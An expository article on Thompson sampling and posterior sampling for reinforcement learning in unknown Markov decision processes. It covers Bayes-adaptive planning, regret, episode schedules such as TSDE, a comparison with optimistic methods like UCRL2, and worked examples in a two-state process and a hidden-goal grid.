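# Thompson sampling for exploration in unknown Markov decision processes, and when learned agents can match it

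## What makes exploration in an unknown environment hard?

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing actions in an environment whose workings are partly unknown. The decision-maker, called the *agent*, may be a program, a robot or a doctor. It assigns probabilities to the different ways the environment might work, draws one of them at random, acts as though it were true, and revises the probabilities based on what happens. William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between two options, as in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) recounts that academic researchers then largely ignored it for decades, apart from a few who reinvented it. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since adopted it.

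An agent that does not know which actions yield the most reward can find out only by trying them, and each time it tries a poor action, it earns less reward than a better one would have brought. Trying actions in order to learn about them is called *exploration*, and taking the action that looks best on current evidence is called *exploitation*. An agent that never explores may settle permanently on a mediocre action, while one that never stops exploring keeps giving up reward to learn things it no longer needs to know. The best balance between the two can be defined precisely, but it is hard to compute.

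### Planning when the environment is known

The usual model of a problem with several steps is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the state that comes next. Rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action and not on how the process got there, which is what "Markov" means. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state, and the *horizon* $H$ is its number of steps. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode on average. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$; with a fixed horizon one can do without it.)

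Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, use an example with only two states and two actions. Whatever the agent does, the process either stays where it is or jumps to the other state. Suppose that each step begun in state 2 brings a reward of 1, that state 1 brings nothing, and that the chances of a jump are these:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| In state 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
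| In state 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An agent that knows these numbers can plan backwards from the end. With one step left, state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. With two steps left, the best action in state 1 is a, worth 0.8, and the best in state 2 is b, which collects 1 and stays put with probability 0.9, for 1.9 in all. With three steps left, an agent in state 1 should again choose a, and can expect 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.68. The general rule is the Bellman equation,

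$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h-1}(s')\Big],$$

where $V_h(s)$ is the value of state $s$ with $h$ steps to go, and $V_0=0$. A policy of always choosing b would earn only 0.78 over the same three steps. Planning of this ordinary kind is cheap, because each step back from the end requires one small calculation per state.

Suppose the agent doesn't know the four jump probabilities. If it tries action b twice in state 1 and nothing happens, it can't tell whether b is a poor action there or it was just unlucky. It also can't learn anything about the actions in state 2 until it gets there. The agent may therefore need to plan its exploration over several steps, accepting some bad ones to reach a state where it can learn something.

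### Beliefs and Thompson's rule

Bayesian methods express ignorance about the environment as probabilities. The *prior* is the set of probabilities before any data, and the *posterior* is the set after the data have come in. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts and $q_u(\text{data})$ for the probability of the data when $\theta=u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta=u\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(u)\,q_u(\text{data})}{\sum_v p(v)\,q_v(\text{data})}.$$

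Suppose the agent knows that action a in state 1 makes the process jump with probability either 0.8 or 0.3, and initially considers the two equally likely. If it tries a and the process jumps, the posterior probability that the true value is 0.8 becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. A second jump raises it to about 0.88. The agent's *belief* is its current posterior.

Thompson studied what statisticians now call a *two-armed bandit*, after the slot machine, which has no states to move between. Each arm $k$ gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $\theta_k$ and otherwise gives 0 (a "Bernoulli" reward), and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over a run of pulls. A convenient way to represent a belief about an arm's success rate is the Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is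 $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ treats all success rates as equally likely. A success adds one to $\alpha$, a failure adds one to $\beta$, and the result is again a Beta distribution, so two counts describe the whole belief about an arm.

Suppose arm A has produced a reward on four of six pulls and arm B on one of two. With uniform priors, the posterior for A is Beta(5, 3), with mean 0.625, and the posterior for B is Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. One round of Thompson sampling then runs as follows.

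1. The agent draws a success rate for each arm from that arm's posterior. Let the draws be 0.58 for A and 0.71 for B.
2. It pulls the arm with the higher draw, here B.
3. It updates the belief about B. If B pays, the new posterior is Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.6; if not, it is Beta(2, 3), with mean 0.4. The belief about A stays as it was.

The agent draws a success rate for each arm, not a hypothetical payout, and Russo and colleagues caution against confusing the two. A draw from B's posterior, Beta(2, 2), exceeds a draw from Beta(5, 3) with probability exactly 1/3, which is also the posterior probability that B is the better arm. Thompson's rule always chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. The probability of choosing B next time rises to 0.47 if this pull of B succeeds and falls to 0.20 if it fails.

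A *greedy* agent, by contrast, always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean, and would stay with A for as long as A's mean remained above 0.5. Russo and colleagues simulated both rules ten thousand times on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After a thousand pulls, Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the vast majority of runs, while the greedy rule sometimes kept choosing a worse one. This can happen when two early successes from the 0.7 arm raise its estimate above the untried arms' 0.5, because further pulls bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5.

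A common remedy, *ε-greedy* exploration, adds random actions to the greedy rule at a fixed rate, but the choice of random action ignores the results so far. In another of the tutorial's examples, the first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the third arm might be the best and the second almost certainly isn't. Random exploration would try the second as often as the third. This waste grows with the number of options. On a road network with 184,756 possible routes between home and work, ε-greedy agents learned far more slowly than one using Thompson sampling.

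### Regret

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. For a bandit with true success rates $\theta$, where $x_t$ is the arm that the agent pulls at time $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$\text{Regret}(T,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k\theta_k-\theta_{x_t}\Big).$$

If A's true rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.8, every pull of A adds 0.2, whether or not that pull happens to pay. For an MDP $M$ played in $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, the same idea reads

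$$\text{Regret}(K,M)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}_M-V^{\pi_k}_M\big),$$

where $V^{*}_M$ is the value of the optimal policy for $M$. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses b loses 1.68 − 0.78 = 0.90 in every episode, and its regret grows in a straight line for ever. An agent that learns the optimal policy loses less and less per episode, so its total flattens out.

All this is for one fixed environment. *Bayesian regret* is the average over environments drawn from the prior $p$:

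$$\text{BayesRegret}(K)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\big[\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K,M)]\big],$$

with the inner average taken over chance outcomes and the agent's own random choices. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns against confusing Bayesian regret with Bayesian algorithms: one can perfectly well measure Thompson sampling, which uses a prior, by its regret in a single fixed environment. The difference matters when one reads a result. A low Bayesian regret is compatible with very poor performance in an environment that the prior makes rare.

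Both measures count reward from the first step. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes another objective that ignores reward from the first few episodes. This favours bolder exploration, since early failures don't lower the score. Two agents can therefore rank differently under the two objectives without either being the better explorer in general.

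### Planning over beliefs

The best strategy has to account for the value of information, which depends on how much time remains to use it. Suppose an agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, and has a uniform prior over the probability that another arm does. With one pull left, the known arm is better, with an expected reward of 0.55 against 0.50. With two pulls left, it is better to try the unknown arm first. That pull earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it gives a reward, which raises the arm's posterior mean to 2/3, and the agent pulls it again; otherwise the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, compared with 1.10 for pulling the known arm twice.

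The general version of this calculation treats what the agent believes as part of the state. Duff and Barto trace the idea to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. The *Bayes-adaptive MDP* has as its states the pairs $(s,b)$ of an environment state and a belief. When the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain, it moves according to

$$P^{+}(s',b'\mid s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\big[P_M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[b'=\text{posterior from } b \text{ after } (s,a,s')\big].$$

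The first factor is the chance of reaching $s'$, averaged over the environments the agent still considers possible. The second is 1 for the belief given by Bayes' rule and 0 for any other. In the two-state example, an agent with a uniform prior that has seen action a jump twice and stay once in state 1 puts the chance of a jump at 3/5, and another jump would raise it to 4/6. The reward is also averaged over the possible environments, $R^{+}(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}[R_M(s,a)]$. If rewards are uncertain too, the agent updates its belief on the reward it observes as well.

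This larger process is fully known, so the Bellman equation applies to it, with $(s,b)$ in place of $s$. The policy that solves it, called the *Bayes-optimal policy*, has the highest expected total reward under the prior, including the later reward it earns by using what it learns. Such a policy reduces uncertainty only insofar as doing so raises the expected return within the horizon (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019, *VariBAD*). If the agent will have $N$ episodes in the same environment, that horizon should cover all $N \times H$ steps.

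The difficulty is the number of beliefs. In the two-state example the belief consists of four Beta distributions, one for each pair of state and action. At every step the agent has two actions and each has two outcomes, so the tree of possible histories branches fourfold. Histories with the same counts lead to the same belief, and a careful program would merge them. From a single prior and a start in state 1, the numbers are:

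| Steps taken | Possible histories | Distinct pairs of state and belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

A computer can still handle two states if it merges histories that produce the same counts. But the belief needs a count for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 8 counts in the two-state example and 400 in a process with ten states and four actions. If any state can follow any other, each step in the larger process has 40 possible continuations, and twenty steps allow about $10^{32}$ histories. Merging helps little there, because two histories seldom fill a table of 400 counts in the same way. Bellman called this growth "the problem of the expanding grid". If the transitions were known, planning for the same process would consider only ten states per step.

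Bandits are an exception. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that, for discounted rewards, it is optimal to compute a number for each arm separately and always pull the arm with the largest. The proof relies on arms staying unchanged when the agent doesn't pull them. In an MDP, an action also moves the agent to a new state with new options, so the problem no longer splits into separate parts. *EUBRL* (2025) still describes full Bayesian planning as typically intractable, and *VariBASed* (2026) adds that even keeping track of the belief usually is too.

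### The need for a reference strategy

Measuring how well an agent explores requires a strategy to compare it with. The obvious choice is the optimal policy for the true environment, which defines regret and sets an upper bound on expected reward. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that the Bayes-optimal policy can reach this bound in special cases, such as when the prior admits only the true model. Otherwise, the agent must usually give up some reward to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who loses time on the first run because he has to accelerate and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is. In the two-pull problem above, an agent told the unknown arm's true rate would earn 1.30 on average, while the best possible explorer earns 1.11. The gap between an agent's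 reward and the upper bound therefore combines the unavoidable loss from learning with the avoidable loss from exploring badly, and the two can't be separated from the size of the gap alone.

The Bayes-optimal policy would separate them, but nobody can compute it outside small or special problems. Thompson sampling is more practical because the agent draws one environment from the posterior and plans in it as an ordinary MDP with known transitions, which takes much less computation than planning over beliefs. It is not optimal, though. In the two-pull problem it earns about 1.07, less than the 1.10 from never trying the unknown arm, because so short a run leaves little time to benefit from exploration. It also still needs a posterior to draw from, and Zintgraf and colleagues point out that this too can be intractable in complicated environments.

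## How does Thompson sampling explore a Markov decision process?

In an MDP, the agent draws a complete environment, with rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action, instead of a success rate for each arm. It then uses this environment to choose a whole policy. The standard form is *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL), which requires a prior over MDPs and a known episode length. PSRL performs four steps in each episode $k$.

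1. The agent draws one MDP, $M_k$, from its current posterior.
2. It computes the policy $\pi_k$ that is optimal for $M_k$, planning backwards from the end of the episode as though $M_k$ were the true environment.
3. It follows $\pi_k$ until the episode ends, whatever happens on the way.
4. It updates the posterior on the rewards and transitions it observed.

Suppose each episode in the two-state example has three steps and starts in state 1, and the agent has uniform priors over the four jump probabilities. It draws jump probabilities of 0.35 for action a and 0.62 for action b in state 1, and 0.20 and 0.71 in state 2. Only state 2 gives a reward, so the best plan for this draw is to leave state 1 by taking b and stay in state 2 by taking a. This plan has an expected reward of 1.35 in the drawn MDP but only 0.66 in the true environment, where both choices are wrong and the best policy earns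 1.68. Now suppose the agent takes b three times in state 1, staying there twice before it jumps. The posterior for b's jump probability in state 1 becomes Beta(2, 3), with mean 0.4, and the chance that the next draw again ranks b above a in that state falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The agent explores because the MDPs it draws from the posterior vary, and they vary most where it has little data. It never calculates the value of information. As the posterior narrows, the draws settle around the true MDP and the policies stop changing. At any stage, PSRL chooses each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal, just as Thompson's rule does with arms.

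### From heuristic to algorithm

*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) introduced the method as "Bayesian dynamic programming". Dearden, Friedman and Andre had already proposed drawing models from a posterior, but they drew new ones as often as possible. Strens argued for keeping each model for several steps so that the agent explores consistently, much as a person tests one hypothesis before forming another.

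He tried it on three small problems. In Chain, one action moves the agent along a row of five states and gives a reward of 10 at the far end, while the other gives a reward of 2 and returns it to the start. One time in five, the action has the opposite effect. Loop has two circular routes from the same start, one with twice the reward of the other. In Maze, which has 264 states, the agent collects flags on its way to a goal. One of the methods he compared it with also learned a model and planned in it, but explored using a hand-made rule that favoured the least-tried action. Another was Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without a model and here explored by occasionally acting at random. The table gives the reward each method received in the first and eighth phases of learning, where a phase is 1,000 steps in Chain and Loop and 20,000 in Maze.

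| Problem | Optimal policy | Strens's method | Planning with a hand-made rule | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3,677 | 3,158, then 3,643 | 2,855, then 3,635 | 1,594, then 1,602 |
| Loop | 400 | 377, then 399.5 | 314, then 394 | 337, then 399.4 |
| Maze | 1,860 to 1,900 (estimate) | 750, then 1,864 | 1,508, then 1,856 | 655, then 1,147 |

In the Maze, Strens's method earned half as much reward as the hand-made rule in the first phase, was still slightly behind in the second, and finished less than one per cent ahead. Exploring 264 states thoroughly takes many steps, so the cruder rule would have been the better choice in a shorter run.

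Strens stated that the method always converges to the optimal policy, but didn't say how fast. It remained a heuristic for the next decade. Osband, Van Roy and Russo then proved the first bound on its regret in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). They also gave the method its present name, partly because the old name suggested that it computes or approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, which it doesn't.

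### Why the agent must keep its guess

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end. There is a reward at one end, and it is equally likely to be at either. The agent can find out which end has the reward only by reaching one of them.

An agent that draws once per episode guesses an end and walks to it, which takes 5 steps. Even if the guess is wrong, it now knows where the reward is, and it will go straight there in the next episode. An agent that makes a fresh draw at every step has the same posterior, and it stays at one half for each end because the agent has learned nothing yet. Each draw therefore sends it left or right like the toss of a coin. If $E(x)$ is the average number of steps it still needs from position $x$, counted from the middle, then

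$$E(x)=1+\tfrac12E(x-1)+\tfrac12E(x+1),\qquad E(5)=E(-5)=0,$$

and the solution is $E(x)=25-x^2$. From the middle it needs 25 steps on average. If an episode lasts ten steps, it reaches an end in the first episode only about 22% of the time. The gap also widens with distance, since $n$ steps become $n^2$: with the ends 50 steps away, the first agent needs 50 steps and the second 2,500.

The problem doesn't arise in a bandit, where a single pull is a complete test of an arm. In an MDP, a test may require a long sequence of actions, and the agent may learn nothing if it stops halfway.

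Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a corridor of this kind, with 100 positions and 150 steps, in which many agents explored at once and pooled their data. Agents that redrew at every step did no better on average as their number grew, because hardly any reached an end. In a second test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through random networks of 100 nodes. Redrawing at every step led to 191% more regret than a method that kept each agent's course steady. Redrawing does harm when later actions undo earlier ones, so it did none in a third test, where an agent chose one of ten chains at the start and could not leave it.

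Keeping one guess for a whole episode can waste steps. If an episode lasts 20 steps, a PSRL agent that finds nothing at the left end after five will stay with its plan for the other fifteen, although it could have walked to the right end in ten. The steadier method in those simulations, which Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call *seed sampling*, avoids this by fixing the randomness instead of the guess. For an unknown quantity with a normal posterior of mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the agent draws $z$ once from a standard normal distribution and uses $\mu_t+\sigma_t z$ at each step, so the guess changes only when the data do. In the corridor, the agent would turn round as soon as it, or any agent sharing its data, had seen an end.

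### When there are no episodes

Many environments never reset, so the agent needs another rule for when to draw again. Strens suggested every $N$ steps, with $N$ about as far as the agent needs to plan ahead. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) notes that some problems have a natural interval, such as a day for a power plant, but explains why a fixed interval is unsatisfactory in general. If it is too short, the agent may never learn the optimal policy, and if it is too long, the agent keeps ignoring what it has learned. If each change of policy also loses some reward, changing at regular intervals makes regret grow linearly forever.

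No schedule can help if mistakes are permanent. Osband and Van Roy describe an agent whose first action takes it either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that never gives any. The agent can't tell beforehand which action leads to which state, and it can't go back. Any method loses half the possible reward on average. Results for environments without resets therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They usually assume a *weakly communicating* MDP, in which, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy, some policy leads from each state to each other state.

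One remedy is to let the intervals grow with the data, so that the agent redraws when it has doubled its experience of some action in some state. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári analysed such a schedule, called Lazy PSRL, in 2015, but their proof contained an error. Proofs about PSRL rely on the fact that, given the data so far, the drawn MDP and the true one have the same distribution. So the optimal reward in the drawn MDP equals, on average, the optimal reward in the true one. This equality holds when the MDP is drawn, but it can fail over a whole episode if the episode's length depends on what happens in the true environment.

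Osband and Van Roy show this with a process that has one state and one action and gives a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. Suppose the agent draws a new model once it receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps. A wrong draw then lasts one step if the true reward is 1, but 1,000 steps if it is 0. Over 1,000 steps, the drawn models therefore predict about 250 more reward than the environment provides, on average, whereas the proof requires an average difference of zero.

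Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an algorithm called *Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes* (TSDE). Let $t_k$ be the time at which episode $k$ starts, $T_{k-1}$ the length of the episode before it, and $N_t(s,a)$ the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ before time $t$. The agent stops and draws again as soon as either of these conditions holds:

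$$t>t_k+T_{k-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad N_t(s,a)>2N_{t_k}(s,a)\ \text{ for some }(s,a).$$

Under the first rule, an episode is at most one step longer than the previous one, so the agent knows the maximum length before it draws. The proof can use that maximum in place of the actual length, which depends on the unknown environment. The second rule ends an episode early when the agent has learned a good deal about some action. Suppose the previous episode lasted 12 steps and the agent has gone right from state 3 four times so far. The new episode ends after 13 steps or when the agent goes right from state 3 for the ninth time in total, whichever comes first.

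An action that the agent has never tried in a state has a count of zero, so its first use ends the episode. In the corridor, a TSDE agent would at first sample a new model each time it tried a new action or reached a new state and acted there. It would follow one policy for longer only once its counts had grown.

The first rule seems to help in practice as well as in the proof. Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 100,000 steps each, and TSDE had lower regret than Lazy PSRL, which uses the doubling idea without the limit on length. They also tried redrawing whenever the agent returns to one chosen state. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent swims along a chain of six states, this did slightly better than TSDE with the first state and much worse with the third. In an unknown environment, nobody can tell in advance which state to choose. Counting visits also takes a huge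 table in a large environment. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) proposes a schedule that needs no counts.

### The optimistic alternative

Before 2013, nearly all exploration methods with proven guarantees relied on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The best known is UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. At the start of an episode the agent estimates every reward and transition probability from its data and puts a margin of error around each. All the MDPs within those margins form a set $\mathcal M_k$ of plausible environments. The agent then plans for the best of them:

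$$\text{UCRL2: }\ (\pi_k,M_k)=\arg\max_{\pi,\;M\in\mathcal M_k}V^{\pi}_{M}\qquad\qquad\text{PSRL: }\ M_k\sim p(M\mid\text{data}),\quad \pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{M_k}$$

UCRL2 measures value by average reward per step. To find the best MDP and its policy together, the planner acts as if the agent could choose the transition probabilities, within the margins, along with its action. An action with little data has wide margins, so the set includes environments in which it leads to high reward, and the agent tries it. If the action isn't good, the agent learns this from trying it. An optimistic agent also crosses the corridor without wavering, since it makes no random draws that could change its direction.

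Osband and colleagues compared the two methods in 2013. One test was RiverSwim, in which the agent starts at the left end, near a small reward. A much larger reward lies at the right end, but swimming right, against the current, often fails, while swimming left always works. They also tested the methods on random MDPs with ten states and five actions. They ran each problem in two versions, one that reset every 20 steps and one that never reset. In the version without resets, both methods started a new episode when a count doubled. The table shows total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations.

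| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, reset every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |
| RiverSwim, reset every 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

The random MDPs favoured PSRL because they came from the same prior that it used. UCRL2 also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless they are rescaled. The rewards in these MDPs must have ranged well beyond that interval, since otherwise no method could lose more than about 10,000 in 10,000 steps. RiverSwim is a better test because it is a fixed environment that the prior did not generate, and PSRL's margin there was even larger.

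Much of that margin comes from UCRL2's caution. For an action tried $N$ times in a given state by step $t$, it allows the estimated transition probabilities to be wrong by a total of $\sqrt{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)/N}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With six states, two actions and the 2013 setting of $\delta=0.05$, this total is above 2 at step 1,000 unless the agent has tried the action in that state at least 238 times. Two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than 2 in total, so with fewer tries UCRL2 rules out no transition probabilities.

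Tighter margins help only partly. In 2013 an optimistic method with a better measure of error still had far more regret than PSRL on RiverSwim. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute the rest of the gap to how UCRL2 combines its margins. UCRL2 sets a margin separately for each state and action, then assumes the most favourable value of all of them at once. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so over many states the errors largely cancel. PSRL's random draw is likewise optimistic about some states and pessimistic about others, so its errors largely cancel too. An optimistic method could in principle use a set that excludes the unlikely combinations, but Osband and Van Roy argue that finding the best MDP in such a set would probably take too much computation. PSRL has to solve only the MDP it drew.

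## How is Thompson sampling computed exactly in a small grid?

Thompson sampling requires a posterior over environments and a planner for the sampled environment. Both are exact in two common cases. In the first, the agent has a finite list of possible environments and keeps a probability for each. In the second, the agent knows neither the transitions nor the rewards, but its prior has a form that lets it apply Bayes' rule by adding to counts.

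### A finite list of hypotheses

Zintgraf and colleagues use a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts at the bottom left and can move up, right, down or left, or stay where it is. Every move succeeds. The agent receives −0.1 for each step on a cell without the goal and 1 for each step on the goal. After 15 steps it returns to the start, and the goal stays in place for the next episode. The agent knows all of this except where the goal is.

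The goal is equally likely to be in any cell except those "around the starting cell". *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses 21 training tasks in the same grid, which is consistent with excluding the start and its three neighbours from the 25 cells. The prior therefore gives each of the 21 remaining cells a probability of 1/21.

The agent updates this list by Bayes' rule. Only the rewards carry information here, and in each environment on the list the observed reward has a probability of either 0 or 1. A cell found empty therefore drops off the list, and the remaining cells share the probability equally. If the goal gave a reward on only four visits in five, a cell would stay on the list after one empty visit, but its probability would fall from 0.048 to 0.010 and every other cell's would rise to 0.050.

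### One run by hand

Let (4, 2) be the cell in the fourth column from the left and the second row from the bottom, so the start is (1, 1). Suppose the goal is at (3, 4), and the agent always moves sideways first and then up or down.

In the first episode the agent draws (4, 2). It goes right three times and up once, passing (3, 1) and (4, 1), which were also possible goals. All three cells are empty, so 18 remain, each with a probability of 1/18. The best policy for the drawn environment is to stay on (4, 2), and an agent that follows PSRL exactly does so for the other 11 steps. In the second episode it draws (1, 4) and rules out that cell and (1, 3). In the third it draws (3, 5), and on the way there it crosses the real goal, (3, 4). The posterior probability of that cell is then 1, so the agent is certain to draw it in the fourth episode.

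| Episode | Cell drawn | Steps to reach it | Cells left on the list afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 4 | 18 | −1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 3 | 16 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (3, 5) | 6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 10.6 |

Each step earns the reward of the cell where it ends. The agent earns only −0.4 in the third episode because it walks over the goal, collects 1, and continues to the cell it had sampled.

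### How long the search takes

Suppose first that each episode tests only the cell the agent has drawn. The draws then go through the $n$ candidates in random order, and the goal is equally likely to come first, second or last. The average number of episodes is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+n}{n}=\frac{n+1}{2},$$

or 11 for 21 cells.

Cells passed on the way shorten the search a good deal. If the 21 cells lay in a line leading away from the start, a trip to a distant cell would test all the nearer ones, and the average would be only 1.8 episodes. The grid falls between these extremes. For a fixed rule about routes, such as sideways first, let $m_u$ be the number of candidate cells whose routes pass through cell $u$ or end there. The agent makes a separate trip to $u$ only if it draws $u$ before any of the cells beyond it, which happens with probability $1/m_u$. With the goal at $g$, the average number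 of episodes up to and including the one that finds it is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_g]=1+\sum_{u\text{ on the way to }g}\frac1{m_u}+\sum_{u\text{ elsewhere}}\frac1{m_u+m_g},$$

where "elsewhere" means neither on the way to $g$ nor beyond it. Each term in the sums is the probability of a fruitless trip to one cell.

Averaged over the 21 possible goals, this comes to 4.8 episodes, less than half of 11, but the number varies widely by goal. A goal at (3, 1) takes 1.4 episodes to find, because 15 of the 21 routes cross it or end there, while a goal at the top of any column takes more than seven.

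### Unknown transitions and rewards

If the agent doesn't know where its actions lead, it needs a belief about the probabilities of all the possible next states. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to many. For one state and action with $S$ possible next states, it has the density

$$p(q_1,\dots,q_S)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{S}q_i^{\alpha_i-1},$$

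and the average probability of next state $i$ is $\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$. When the agent takes the action and arrives in state $i$, it adds one to $\alpha_i$, and the posterior is again a Dirichlet. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to 1 gives a uniform prior, the choice in *Accelerating the Computation of UCB and Related Indices for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their 2013 simulations Osband and colleagues used $1/S$ instead, so that the whole prior weighs as much as one observation.

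The difference matters when there are many states. Suppose the agent starts with no knowledge of how its actions work in the five-by-five grid, then tries "up" four times from one cell. It moves up three times and slips right once. Its belief about the next attempt is as follows.

| Next cell | Every $\alpha_i=1$ | Every $\alpha_i=1/25$ |
|---|---|---|
| The cell above | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| The cell to the right | 0.07 | 0.21 |
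| The other 23 cells together | 0.79 | 0.18 |

With the uniform prior, the agent still expects to land somewhere it has never reached from that cell. The models it samples will contain many shortcuts that don't exist, and it will have to try them. If the agent knows it can only move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, it needs to consider at most five outcomes for each action, which largely removes the problem.

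If rewards are 0 or 1, the agent can keep a Beta distribution for each state and action, as it would for a bandit arm. Osband and colleagues assumed normally distributed rewards with unknown mean and variance, for which the matching prior is the normal-gamma. To draw a whole MDP, the agent draws from each of these distributions separately. One standard way to draw from a Dirichlet is to draw a number from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_i$ for each next state $i$, then divide each number by their total.

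Both methods are exact, but for different priors. If the agent gave each cell of the hidden-goal grid its own uniform Beta prior for the chance of a reward, one empty visit would lower the expected chance for that cell from 1/2 to 1/3, and ten empty visits would lower it to 1/12. The agent would keep returning to empty cells. Finding the goal would also tell it nothing about the other cells, because this prior doesn't include the fact that there is only one goal. A list of 21 hypotheses does include that fact, and an agent using the list can rule out an empty cell after one visit.

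### The cost of planning

The planner solves the Bellman equation for the drawn MDP by *backward induction*, working back from the end of the episode. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, it computes $H\times S\times A$ values, and each requires a sum over $S$ next states, for a total of about $HS^2A$ multiplications. That is 46,875 for the five-by-five grid if any cell might follow any other. For ten states, four actions and twenty steps it is 8,000, whereas planning over beliefs for the same process involves about $10^{32}$ histories. A thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps require a billion multiplications. PSRL does this computation once per episode. Drawing the MDP takes less work, only about $S^2A$ random numbers.

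If each action has only a few possible results, the planner only has to consider those. In the hidden-goal grid, each action leads to exactly one cell, so 1,875 steps of arithmetic are enough. The planner doesn't need even this calculation, because the best policy for a known goal is to walk there and stay.

*Accelerating the Computation of UCB* describes a variant that needs less computation. At every step, the agent draws new transition probabilities only for the actions available in its current state, and takes the values of later states from its current estimates. This requires fewer random draws, but the agent no longer follows one imagined environment from start to finish, which is what makes PSRL's exploration consistent.

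### Which shortest path?

Backward induction does not fully determine the policy. With the goal $d\geq1$ steps away and $h\geq d$ steps left, the value in the hidden-goal grid is

$$V_h=(h-d+1)-0.1\,(d-1),$$

which depends on the distance alone. Whenever the drawn goal is both above the agent and to its right, "up" and "right" are equally good. There are 4 shortest paths from the start to (4, 2), and 70 to the opposite corner. The drawn environment gives no reason to prefer one, because in it every cell but the goal is known to be empty. In the real environment the paths differ, since some of them pass more cells that are still on the list.

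A program needs a rule for choosing between equally good actions. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) includes "a defined tie-breaking rule" in its description of Thompson sampling for bandits. Many programs take whichever of the best actions comes first in a list. If the list begins "up, right", the agent always goes up first, which by symmetry scores the same in this grid as always going right first. Another natural rule is a staircase, where the agent alternates between right and up until it reaches the drawn cell's row or column, then goes straight to the cell. The formula above gives these averages for one draw per episode.

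| Route | Candidates tested on the first trip | Episodes to find the goal | Trips to test all 21 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for cells on the way | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Staircase | 2.9 | 5.8 | 12.6 |
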